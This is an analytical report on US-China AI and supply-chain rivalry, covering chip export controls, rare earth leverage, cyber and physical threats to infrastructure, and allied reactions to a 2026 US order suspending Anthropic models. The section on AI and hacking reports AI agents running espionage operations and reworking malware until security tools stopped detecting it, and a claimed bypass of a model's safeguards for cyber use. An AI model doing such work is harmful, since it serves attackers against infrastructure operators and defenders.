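Evasion has weakened the controls without defeating them. The smuggling through Malaysia was small by industry standards. Renting may have mattered more, and rented chips presumably don't count towards China's 10% because they sit outside the country. Nobody has published a good figure for how much Chinese companies rent. The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, but the general rule against large-scale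 renting came only in November 2026.

The best case for the controls begins with the growth of AI compute, which has been about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that starts with 10% of the total and adds none will have 3% a year later, even if all its machines still work. If AI is beginning to speed up AI research, this is the worst time to be short of compute, and the United States can impose the shortage at the cost of some lost sales. China can't easily make up the difference with electricity, money or clever engineering, or it would have done so by now. A realist would add that it doesn't matter whether Beijing makes concessions, because the aim is to keep a rival weaker.

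Huang made the best-known case against export controls. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". He argued that sales to China pay for American research and keep Chinese developers using American technology, whereas controls give Huawei customers it could never have won by itself. The argument is reasonable in principle, since it is Hirschman's influence effect. But it assumes that Beijing would let its companies stay dependent if Washington let them buy. In 2026 Washington allowed purchases within limits, and Beijing scrutinized them. If Beijing wants to stop using American chips, it will support Huawei with or without American controls.

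A better argument is that the controls invite retaliation. Keeping chips from China reduces Nvidia's revenue, but it may also leave car factories idle for lack of magnets, and perhaps one day stop missile production. The first rounds of controls did the United States little harm of this kind because China's early responses were mild. By October 2025, however, China was responding to a US rule about subsidiaries by threatening trade in products all over the world.

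The core controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment seem worth keeping, on the evidence so far, for a government that cares mainly about relative power. They have held China back in a field that looks increasingly important, and China has tolerated them for four years. The case for adding more companies and products is much weaker, since each addition gains less and might provoke another round of supply cutoffs. The controls haven't changed any important Chinese policy. The six-week-old rule on affiliates gave Washington more leverage in negotiation than the chip controls did, because Washington was willing to give it up.

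### What China gained from its minerals

China's rare earth controls produced results much faster than U.S. chip controls because car factories use up rare earth magnets every day, while a chip keeps working for years after its maker stops selling to you. In a two-month dispute, withholding magnets does far more visible damage, and elected politicians tend to notice damage that comes that quickly. Withholding chips may do more damage if the dispute lasts five years.

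Beijing got the affiliates rule suspended, and it may also have won the H200 sales, which Trump cleared in December 2025, soon after Busan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the sales as part of a special licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing, but Technopolis News says that Huang and Trump brokered it. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the chips fits the second account better, because a government that had fought hard for a concession would probably have been keener to use it.

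What China didn't get was an end to the main chip controls, and in November 2026 Washington tightened them.

The October 2025 rules remain a very large threat. The IEA estimates that full enforcement by China would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. Car making accounts for about half of the total. The estimate is the value of goods that depend on the materials, not a forecast of losses, though even a tenth of it would be $650 billion a year. Some factories would find substitutes or get licences, and China would lose customers too.

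China will probably keep this advantage for most of the next decade, at least for magnets. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026) reports that the top supplier's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. The share will fall to 70% by 2035 if every planned project opens on time. A supplier with 70% of a market still has a great deal of power over it. Magnet production is further behind, since planned factories could use only about a third of the material that mines outside China would be producing by then.

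Equipment and customers are bigger obstacles to building a rare earth supply chain outside China than money. The IEA puts the investment needed at about $60 billion over ten years, which is small next to American spending on data centres. Rare earths make up less than 1% of the value of a car, so paying double for them would add less than $400 to the price of a $40,000 car. But a new refinery or magnet factory needs specialised equipment that few companies outside China make and that can take several years to arrive. It also needs customers who will promise to keep buying when Chinese magnets are cheaper, and most won't. This is why Teer wants allied governments to create the demand through tariffs and purchasing rules instead of only subsidising supply.

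Other remedies are quicker. After China restricted rare earths in 2010, Japan's government and industry worked on using less of them, and Japan now needs 30% less than it did then. A stockpile would help even sooner. The IEA estimates that a stockpile big enough to replace a year of at-risk imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. Even if a full cutoff would cost only 1% of the $6.5 trillion and had only a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss would be $650 million, more than three times the cost of the stockpile. But most of the material to fill it has to come from China, which can see what the buyers are doing.

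Replacing China's rare earths would still leave other dependences, which Teer says include batteries, some chemicals and gases, and older types of chip. The IEA found that refining of the main energy minerals became more concentrated over the past two years. China supplied most of the growth in refined output for each mineral except nickel, for which Indonesia supplied most of it.

### Is this mutual deterrence?

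The United States and China seem to have partly deterred each other in the autumn of 2025. Two states deter each other when each holds back from something it would otherwise do because it expects the other to retaliate. Each government took a step that could seriously harm the other, saw the retaliation it faced, and agreed to stop. Trump's remark about avoiding a "blow up" suggests that fear of Chinese retaliation was still shaping American decisions a year later.

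The supply cutoffs also make the sale of H200s to China look like weaker evidence against offensive realism than it did earlier. If China could retaliate by closing American factories, Washington had no easy way to hold its rival back. Mearsheimer argues that great powers stop when going further would do them too much harm, and the sales may be an example. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because Nvidia's lobbying and the 25% tariff explain the sales about as well.

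But deterrence did not stop the rule on rented chips. Washington issued it on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to see Xi, a week after China had renewed the truce for only two months. China could have let the suspension of its gallium ban lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension. Perhaps Beijing was deterred, or didn't think the rule worth a fight before it knew how strictly Washington would enforce it. It may also have been keeping a promise, since its officials tied the tariff extension earlier that month to what the two presidents had agreed in Washington. The simplest reading is that each side can still take limited steps, and that the threat of retaliation applies mainly to big ones. Nuclear rivals behave similarly when they avoid a major war but keep fighting small ones.

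China kept using its minerals as leverage during the truce. It left the April licensing requirements in place and held down exports that the truce was supposed to restore. In January 2026 it also tightened controls on exports to Japan, so any protection the truce gives covers the United States but not its allies.

An important difference from nuclear weapons is that a mineral monopoly becomes less threatening when the other side builds its own factories. If either country were about to escape its dependence, the other would have a reason to use its advantage while it still could. According to figures from the IEA and Epoch AI, neither is close. China will still dominate magnets in the early 2030s, and Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. So for a few years neither side has much reason to hurry, even if the truce comes up for renewal every two months.

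## Can threats to power grids, cables, data centres and chip factories coerce a great power?

Threats to power grids, cables and data centres seem unlikely to make a great power give way. Attacks on them can do serious damage and slow an enemy's forces once a war has begun, but they are hard to threaten in advance because secrecy helps them succeed. Taiwan's chip factories differ because the United States and China would both suffer if a war destroyed them.

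A state might attack a rival's infrastructure to coerce it, to weaken its war effort or to send a signal. Coercion means causing or threatening harm, such as a blackout, so that the rival's government accepts a demand. Cutting power to a port weakens a war effort by delaying troops and ammunition, whatever the government decides. A signal is a limited attack that expresses anger or shows what the attacker could do next. Coercion and signalling normally require the victim to know who is responsible, while an attack on a war effort can be anonymous and works best as a surprise.

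### What a threat needs

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. An attacker can take what it wants by force, or it can coerce the target into handing it over by threatening harm it hasn't yet done. "The power to hurt is bargaining power," Schelling wrote. For coercion to work, the target has to know about the threat and what it must do, believe the attacker would go through with it, and expect to escape the harm by complying.

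Suppose a state demands a concession worth 100 and threatens a blackout that would cost its rival 300.

| Situation | Damage from an attack | Chance of attack if the rival refuses | Chance if it concedes | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat meets all three conditions | 300 | 50% | 0% | 150 | 100 |
| The rival learns of the access and closes most of it | 60 | 50% | 0% | 30 | 100 |
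| The rival doubts the attacker would dare | 300 | 20% | 0% | 60 | 100 |
| The rival expects an attack even if it concedes | 300 | 50% | 40% | 150 | 220 |

The first row is the only one in which the rival does better by conceding. The second row shows a problem specific to hacking. Displaying a missile in a parade doesn't make it less dangerous, but a utility can change a stolen password once it knows about the theft. An attacker that proves it has access will therefore probably lose it, and access that stays secret doesn't frighten anyone.

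A state can threaten a rival's infrastructure without revealing which systems it has compromised, but such a vague warning is easy to fake, so the target has less reason to believe it. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had been placing malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to Moscow. The story didn't identify the systems, so Russia would have had to search for them. Donald Trump denied the story.

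Schelling thought it easier to deter a state from doing something than to compel it to act, because a deterred state can comply by doing nothing and may not have to admit that it gave in. A threat to black out American cities if the United States defends Taiwan is therefore more likely to work than one meant to make it withdraw from Asia.

Even heavy attacks on a grid can fail to coerce. Russia began bombing Ukraine's power system on a large scale in October 2022. More than three years later, Moscow was still likely to continue a war of attrition to wear down Ukraine's ability and will to resist, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The United States and China can retaliate far more heavily than Ukraine can, so they should be even harder to coerce.

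### Chinese hackers in American utilities

The most important case between the United States and China is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its break-ins at infrastructure organisations in Guam and the mainland United States from mid-2021. Guam has American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia during a crisis.

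In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI went further, saying they had high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* explains that the group's behaviour didn't look like ordinary spying. It broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, did little there except look around and steal passwords, and came back over several years to make sure it could still get in. It had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. In one confirmed case it had reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second.

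This is good evidence of preparation, but the agencies did not report that the group had turned anything off. Access to a power company's systems also doesn't prove a plan to sabotage it. In August 2026 American authorities disrupted another Chinese campaign, whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). A researcher quoted in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* thought that campaign looked like "classic espionage" because it had lasted so long and the hackers had stolen data.

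Volt Typhoon is still inside some American utilities, even though its campaign has been discovered. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, found that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025 and had begun to steal operational data from equipment connected to control networks. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quotes Dragos's chief executive, Rob Lee, as saying there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find". Several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but Lee thinks many water utilities never will.

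In early 2024, the American government broke up a network of hijacked devices that the group used to hide its tracks. The newest findings, published on 28 October 2026 by researchers at the telecoms company Lumen, show that the group now assembles a new chain of hijacked devices for each operation and takes it apart afterwards. It can rebuild a chain in less than two minutes. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Lumen had notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors and organisations in water, energy, rail and aviation. Lumen warned that this was not a full count. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources as saying that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

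China has publicly denied involvement in the Volt Typhoon intrusions, but its officials may have used them as a threat in private. At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans in the room took them as an admission. American officials concluded that the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan, according to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*.

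If China meant its hints as a threat, the timing made sense. Washington had already found and publicised some of the break-ins, so China gave away little by hinting at them, and any undetected break-ins would preserve part of the threat. But the Americans had to infer what China wanted. They would also doubt that China would black out American cities in peacetime, when the United States might respond with much more than hacking. The threat would be more believable if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan.

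There is no public evidence that the hint changed American policy on Taiwan. The visible response has been to prepare for an attack. In May 2026 CISA started CI Fortify, a programme that tells operators to assume that in a conflict their internet, telephone and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will have some access to their control networks (Route Fifty, *CISA unveils CI Fortify to help secure critical infrastructure during conflicts*, 2026). It also tells them to plan to isolate important systems and recover quickly. Such planning reduces the damage from an attack without requiring anyone to find every intruder.

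Slowing an American mobilisation is the more convincing purpose, and the one American authorities emphasise. It explains why the group works so hard to hide, which would be strange if it mainly wanted to be feared. Some of the victims named by CISA are small organisations that provide critical services to important places, which would make them sensible targets for delaying a military movement. A week's delay could matter a great deal at the start of a war over Taiwan, but much less in a war that lasted two years.

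American planners still can't tell whether China is preparing to seize Taiwan or only to keep the United States out of a war that China hopes to avoid. ODNI judged in March 2026 that China was building the ability to take the island by force but would probably prefer to create the conditions for peaceful unification. Access to a power company would be useful for either plan, so the security dilemma applies here too.

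### How AI changes the cost of breaking in

AI could make hidden access easier to replace. Suppose a state has access to 100 utilities and would lose 80 of them by revealing that access to make a threat. If its hackers can break into ten new utilities a month, replacing the 80 takes eight months. If AI lets them break into 40 a month, it takes only two, so showing what it can do sets the state back less.

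The AI-run Chinese espionage campaign described earlier shows how AI can reduce the human work involved in hacking. People mostly chose targets and approved the important steps, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If each target took two hours of the model's time and ten minutes of a person's, one person could keep about twelve operations going at once. The hackers mostly used freely available tools, but they built their own software to coordinate them.

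By September 2026 this way of working had spread to every type of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its tools and, if so, altered them until they went undetected. Defenders could once slow an attacker by learning to recognise its tools, and this automation removes part of that advantage. Both Anthropic documents cover only misuse of Anthropic's own models, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

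Anthropic's investigators say that the sophistication of an attack is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, which is also a drawback for a state that wants to threaten a rival. If a lone criminal can run an operation that used to need a team of experts, a government that wants its rival to recognise a warning has to identify itself in some other way. An impostor could also send a warning in that government's name.

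These cases involved stealing information, which is very different from causing a lasting blackout. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the models in the National Cyber Security Centre's simulated attack did much worse when they had to manage several processes at once, which coordinated sabotage would presumably require. Defenders can also use AI to look for intruders, although that won't help a small water utility much if nobody there has time to act on the results. Trying to break in has clearly become easier, but there is much less evidence that it has become easier to cause precise, lasting physical damage.

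### Damaged undersea cables

It is hard to show that damage to an undersea cable was deliberate. The cable industry counts roughly 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide, and fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of them. A broken cable is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, even if a suspicious ship was passing over it.

| Incident | Suspected ship | How far investigators showed intent |
|---|---|---|
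| Two cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, February 2023 | A Chinese fishing boat and a cargo ship | Taiwan suspected the ships but did not show that the damage was deliberate |
| A gas pipeline and data cables in the Gulf of Finland, October 2023 | Newnew Polar Bear, Hong Kong flag | Chinese investigators blamed a storm |
| Two data cables in the Baltic, November 2024 | Yi Peng 3, Chinese flag | Swedish investigators could not determine whether it was deliberate |
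| A power cable and four data cables between Finland and its neighbours, December 2024 | Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil products | Finnish prosecutors charged three officers, but a court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction |
| A cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands, February 2025 | Hong Tai 58, with a Chinese crew | A Taiwanese court sent the captain to prison for three years, but nobody proved that Beijing gave an order |

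The Penghu case is the strongest evidence of sabotage, since it ended in a conviction. The number of Baltic incidents in so short a time is suspicious, but the Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American and European intelligence officials were coming to see the damage as accidents caused by inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships. Some officials and politicians in the region disagreed.

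Even if some of the damage was deliberate, no public demand came with it. A state that insists its ship caused the damage by accident can't easily demand something in return for stopping. It could still learn how quickly the other side notices and repairs a break, and it could wear down a smaller neighbour without giving that neighbour a clear reason to retaliate.

The effect of cutting a cable also depends on how many other routes can carry its traffic. Matsu's roughly 13,000 residents had very poor internet access for weeks after losing both cables, but losing one Penghu cable caused little disruption because traffic moved to others. The United States and China have many more connections, over land as well as under the sea, so a few cuts would hardly coerce either of them. Cutting most of Taiwan's cables at the start of an invasion would be far more useful to the attacker, because it could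 isolate the government from its allies just when it needed help.

### Data centres in the Iran war

On 1 March 2026, while American and Israeli forces were attacking Iran, Iran attacked Amazon data centres with drones. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

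Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region offline, disrupting banking, payments, food delivery and business software. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one failure won't stop everything. This protects well against a fire in one building, but less well against an enemy that attacks several on the same day.

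Iran's purpose is less certain than the damage. Its state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If so, the strike was an attack on the war effort, but a government might also say this to justify hitting a civilian business. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations, as *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

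There is no sign that the strikes coerced the United States. The American campaign was continuing when ODNI published its assessment on 18 March. Much of the harm fell on customers in the Gulf, so the strikes may have put more pressure on the countries that host American companies than on Washington.

The attack matters for AI because American companies plan much larger sites in the same region. Trump announced agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 to build data centres for frontier AI there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) identifies four dangers in building them abroad:

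- Spies or insiders could steal a model's parameters or sabotage the site.
- The host country's laws could force a company to hand over data or change how it operates.
- The host could gain leverage over the United States, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive.
- An enemy could simply destroy it.

Companies can reinforce buildings, put them underground, jam drones or buy air defences. Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, which could also attack the power supply. The host country can't guarantee safety by contract either. Washington might have to defend the sites itself, which would give it another commitment in a dangerous region.

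How much the danger should matter depends on what a data centre does. A site that answers customers' questions works better near its users, and a company with enough spare capacity can send the work elsewhere if the site fails. Companies can train a frontier model almost anywhere, so they have less reason to do it within range of Iranian drones. Brookings doesn't oppose building data centres abroad, but wants Washington to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries.

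By the rough Carnegie estimate described earlier, a one-year delay costs a data centre about 5% of its value. If that is right, opening a year sooner in the Gulf is worthwhile only if the added risk of losing the whole site is below about 5%. Before March 2026, a company might have treated that risk as close to zero.

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out that data centres inside the United States and China also have fixed, known locations. But bombing one would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Hitting an American company's data centre in a smaller country is less dangerous, so overseas sites are more tempting to a state that wants to hurt the United States without starting a much larger war.

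### Taiwan's chip factories

Factories in Taiwan, most of them belonging to TSMC, make around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. People who think these factories help prevent a war call them a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book. They argue that China would hesitate to invade because it would lose chips its industry needs, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend Taiwan because it would lose them too.

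The opposite argument is that Taiwan's chip factories make it a more attractive target. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-linked think tank, said China must seize TSMC if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. But capturing the factories would probably gain China little, because they depend on foreign machines, parts, chemicals and software, and on engineers who might leave or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said an invasion would make the factories inoperable.

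Destroying the factories, or cutting them off with a blockade, is a more serious possibility. Suppose losing them would once have harmed the United States and China equally, by 100 units each, but American export controls have since kept so many of the best chips out of China that its loss would be only 40. The same destruction would now leave China better off relative to the United States, which should matter to an offensive realist. The controls that slow China's AI industry therefore also weaken the silicon shield.

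Still, chips are only part of what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that such a war would cost China nearly 17% of its GDP in the first year and the United States about 7%, because China would also lose much of its trade. China claimed Taiwan long before the island made advanced chips, so the factories are unlikely to decide whether there is a war, though they do affect how much one would cost.

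In *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in a US Army journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed increasing China's losses from an invasion by having Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. China would know about the threat and could avoid it by not invading, so two of Schelling's conditions are easy to meet. Making the threat credible is harder, because Taiwan would be wrecking its own most valuable industry after the invasion had already begun. McKinney and Harris therefore suggested a mechanism that an invasion would trigger automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy the factories in peacetime.

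The shield probably influences Washington more than Beijing. The United States is already trying to depend less on Taiwan, and TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. This protects American industry but also removes one reason to defend the island. Taiwan's government has tried to keep TSMC's newest manufacturing methods at home so that the United States will continue to need Taiwan.

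## How do other states respond to American and Chinese control of AI?

Most other governments continue to use American AI while funding alternatives to it. In June 2026 the US government abruptly cut the rest of the world off from two of the best models, which angered its allies. Thirteen days later the European Union announced that it had joined an American-led group to secure AI supply chains. European countries depend on Chinese minerals as well as American models, and none of them could easily build a frontier model alone.

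### Balancing against threats

Realists usually discuss four responses to a powerful state. A weaker state can balance against it, or bandwagon by joining the stronger side for protection or a share of the gains. It can hedge by working with one great power while keeping an alternative in case the relationship goes bad. Or it can free-ride and let other states carry the burden.

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats and not power alone. He judges how threatening a state is by its total resources, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. After 1945, Western Europe allied with America against the Soviet Union, although balancing against power alone would have meant allying against America, by far the richest country. The Soviet Union had fewer resources, but it had a huge army in the middle of Germany. Walt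 expected most states to balance, and thought weak states with no useful allies were the most likely to bandwagon.

Distance hardly matters for AI, because an American company can cut off a customer in Tokyo as easily as one in Toronto. How aggressive the supplier seems matters more. By Walt's reasoning, a government can rely fairly comfortably on a supplier that could cut it off, if it doesn't expect to be cut off. An offensive realist would tell the same government to prepare for the worst, since intentions can change. By early 2026 many governments had begun to doubt American intentions. Trump had imposed unexpected tariffs and demanded Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. Walt (2026) wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to such threats.

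### The June 2026 order

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter imposing the licence requirement described earlier at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The requirement covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models, and applied even to foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours.

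*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about the danger the models posed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could allow it to be used as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Politics may have played a part, since the administration was already feuding with Anthropic, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

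The order was legally new in two ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to bring such use under export controls, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

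The order was also unusually broad. It relied partly on rules about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered people from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to chip exporters, but those letters concerned particular customers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order thrown out.

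Washington relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the organisations that could now use the model were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

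### How allies reacted

Allies were upset mainly because Washington had treated them like everyone else. The leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, met in France a few days after the order, which Emmanuel Macron called "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said he would challenge anyone "to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The British member of parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5.

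Other states mostly asked for better access. G7 leaders raised with Lutnick the idea of letting trusted countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Macron also argued for this, but promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

Many European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejected this in *The Anthropic episode* (2026), arguing that the order, whether justified or excessive, was not a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right, since American customers also lost access and the order lasted less than three weeks. By Walt's reasoning, a careless supplier is less threatening than a hostile one. But Washington's lack of hostile intent did not help a hospital that had just lost its model,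 and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers usually had no legal remedy under their contracts.

### Why AI is harder to replace than GPS

Allies may pay for a substitute even if nobody has cut them off. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI companies make American assurances even less believable, because the companies answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But the companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to lobby against cutoffs.

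The bigger difference is that a navigation system has a fixed job. Once Europe had enough satellites in orbit, ships could use Galileo to find their position whatever Washington did, and with ordinary maintenance they will still be able to in ten years. An AI model that is excellent today, however, may be well behind its rivals in a year.

As a rough estimate, a smaller country could train a model about a year behind the best one for a tenth of what the leader spends. This estimate uses two figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and better methods have halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train now, the best model of a year ago would have cost about $286 million, and a country could match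 it today for about $100 million.

If the country's budget stays at $100 million, it falls further behind:

| | Cost of training a frontier model | How far behind a $100 million model is |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 billion | 1.0 years |
| In one year | $3.5 billion | 1.6 years |
| In two years | $12 billion | 2.1 years |

To stay one year behind, the country would have to raise its spending 3.5-fold every year. The real gap would probably be wider, because the estimate leaves out failed experiments and assumes that the leaders' methods quickly become known. Training on the outputs of stronger models could narrow the gap, and costs may be growing more slowly. Still, a country that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to rebuild it repeatedly.

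### What countries can build for themselves

Running a model costs far less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars to run good open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for its government and critical infrastructure. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language might cost only a few million more. By contrast, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they call the normal unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much as 180 megawatts of power.

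A country that runs its own models still has to import the chips, but the chips it has already installed keep working if the seller stops selling to it. Defensive tasks such as sorting through security logs or deciding which software to repair first don't usually require a frontier model. However, attackers could still use better models than the defenders have.

Very few governments could train a frontier model, since the United States and China hold about 90% of the compute. Several other governments are still spending heavily on AI. The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

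On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a larger package for chips, data centres, cloud computing and software. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the package calls for €422 billion over ten years, though the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control.

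The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, which is growth of at most 25% a year. The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because data centre capacity is measured in power and newer chips do more computation with the same power. But Europe's share of AI compute would probably fall even if the plan succeeded.

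Much of what countries call sovereign AI also involves foreign partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national projects had at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that leaves an American cloud for a national data centre full of American chips has mostly replaced its dependence on the cloud with dependence on the chips. The move still makes a sudden cutoff easier to survive, because the government would have years to find new chips instead of hours to find a new model.

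Some countries have chosen more modest aims. India supports models such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages and already used in health care and education. Japan funds some domestic models and compute as a fallback but still relies on global suppliers. The Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. That is good advice for most office work but worse for cyber defence, where the gap in the Kimi K3 tests was much larger.

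### Chinese models as insurance

A government that wants protection from an American cutoff can download a good Chinese open-weight model today, and neither the United States nor China can easily take it away. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the order made this option more attractive because no country can suddenly ban an open model everywhere. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also says that some countries may turn to Chinese suppliers.

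A country can keep using the open Chinese models it already has, but Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack China. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, so a model that helps protect a ministry may also help the people attacking it.

Washington might restrict the Chinese models too. After reports in July 2026 that it was considering this, an association of small technology companies wrote to the White House to defend American developers' access to open models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement supporting open models, saying that defenders needed them to keep up with attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite that week. American restrictions would bind American cloud companies first, and perhaps allied ones later. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise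 governments to store their own copies of models they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them, instead of relying on a website or cloud service to keep offering them.

A user can run a Chinese model without siding with China, because doing so requires no promise to Beijing and the user can quickly switch to another model. A government that also bought Chinese chips, cloud services and maintenance would be closer to bandwagoning, because those would be harder to replace.

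### Pax Silica

The United States has been offering its partners a reason to stay aligned with it through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in December 2025. The initiative brings together countries that supply minerals, chips, energy, money and engineering for AI. It had 24 members by late June 2026, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a related statement on AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, Germany and the United Arab Emirates among the members.

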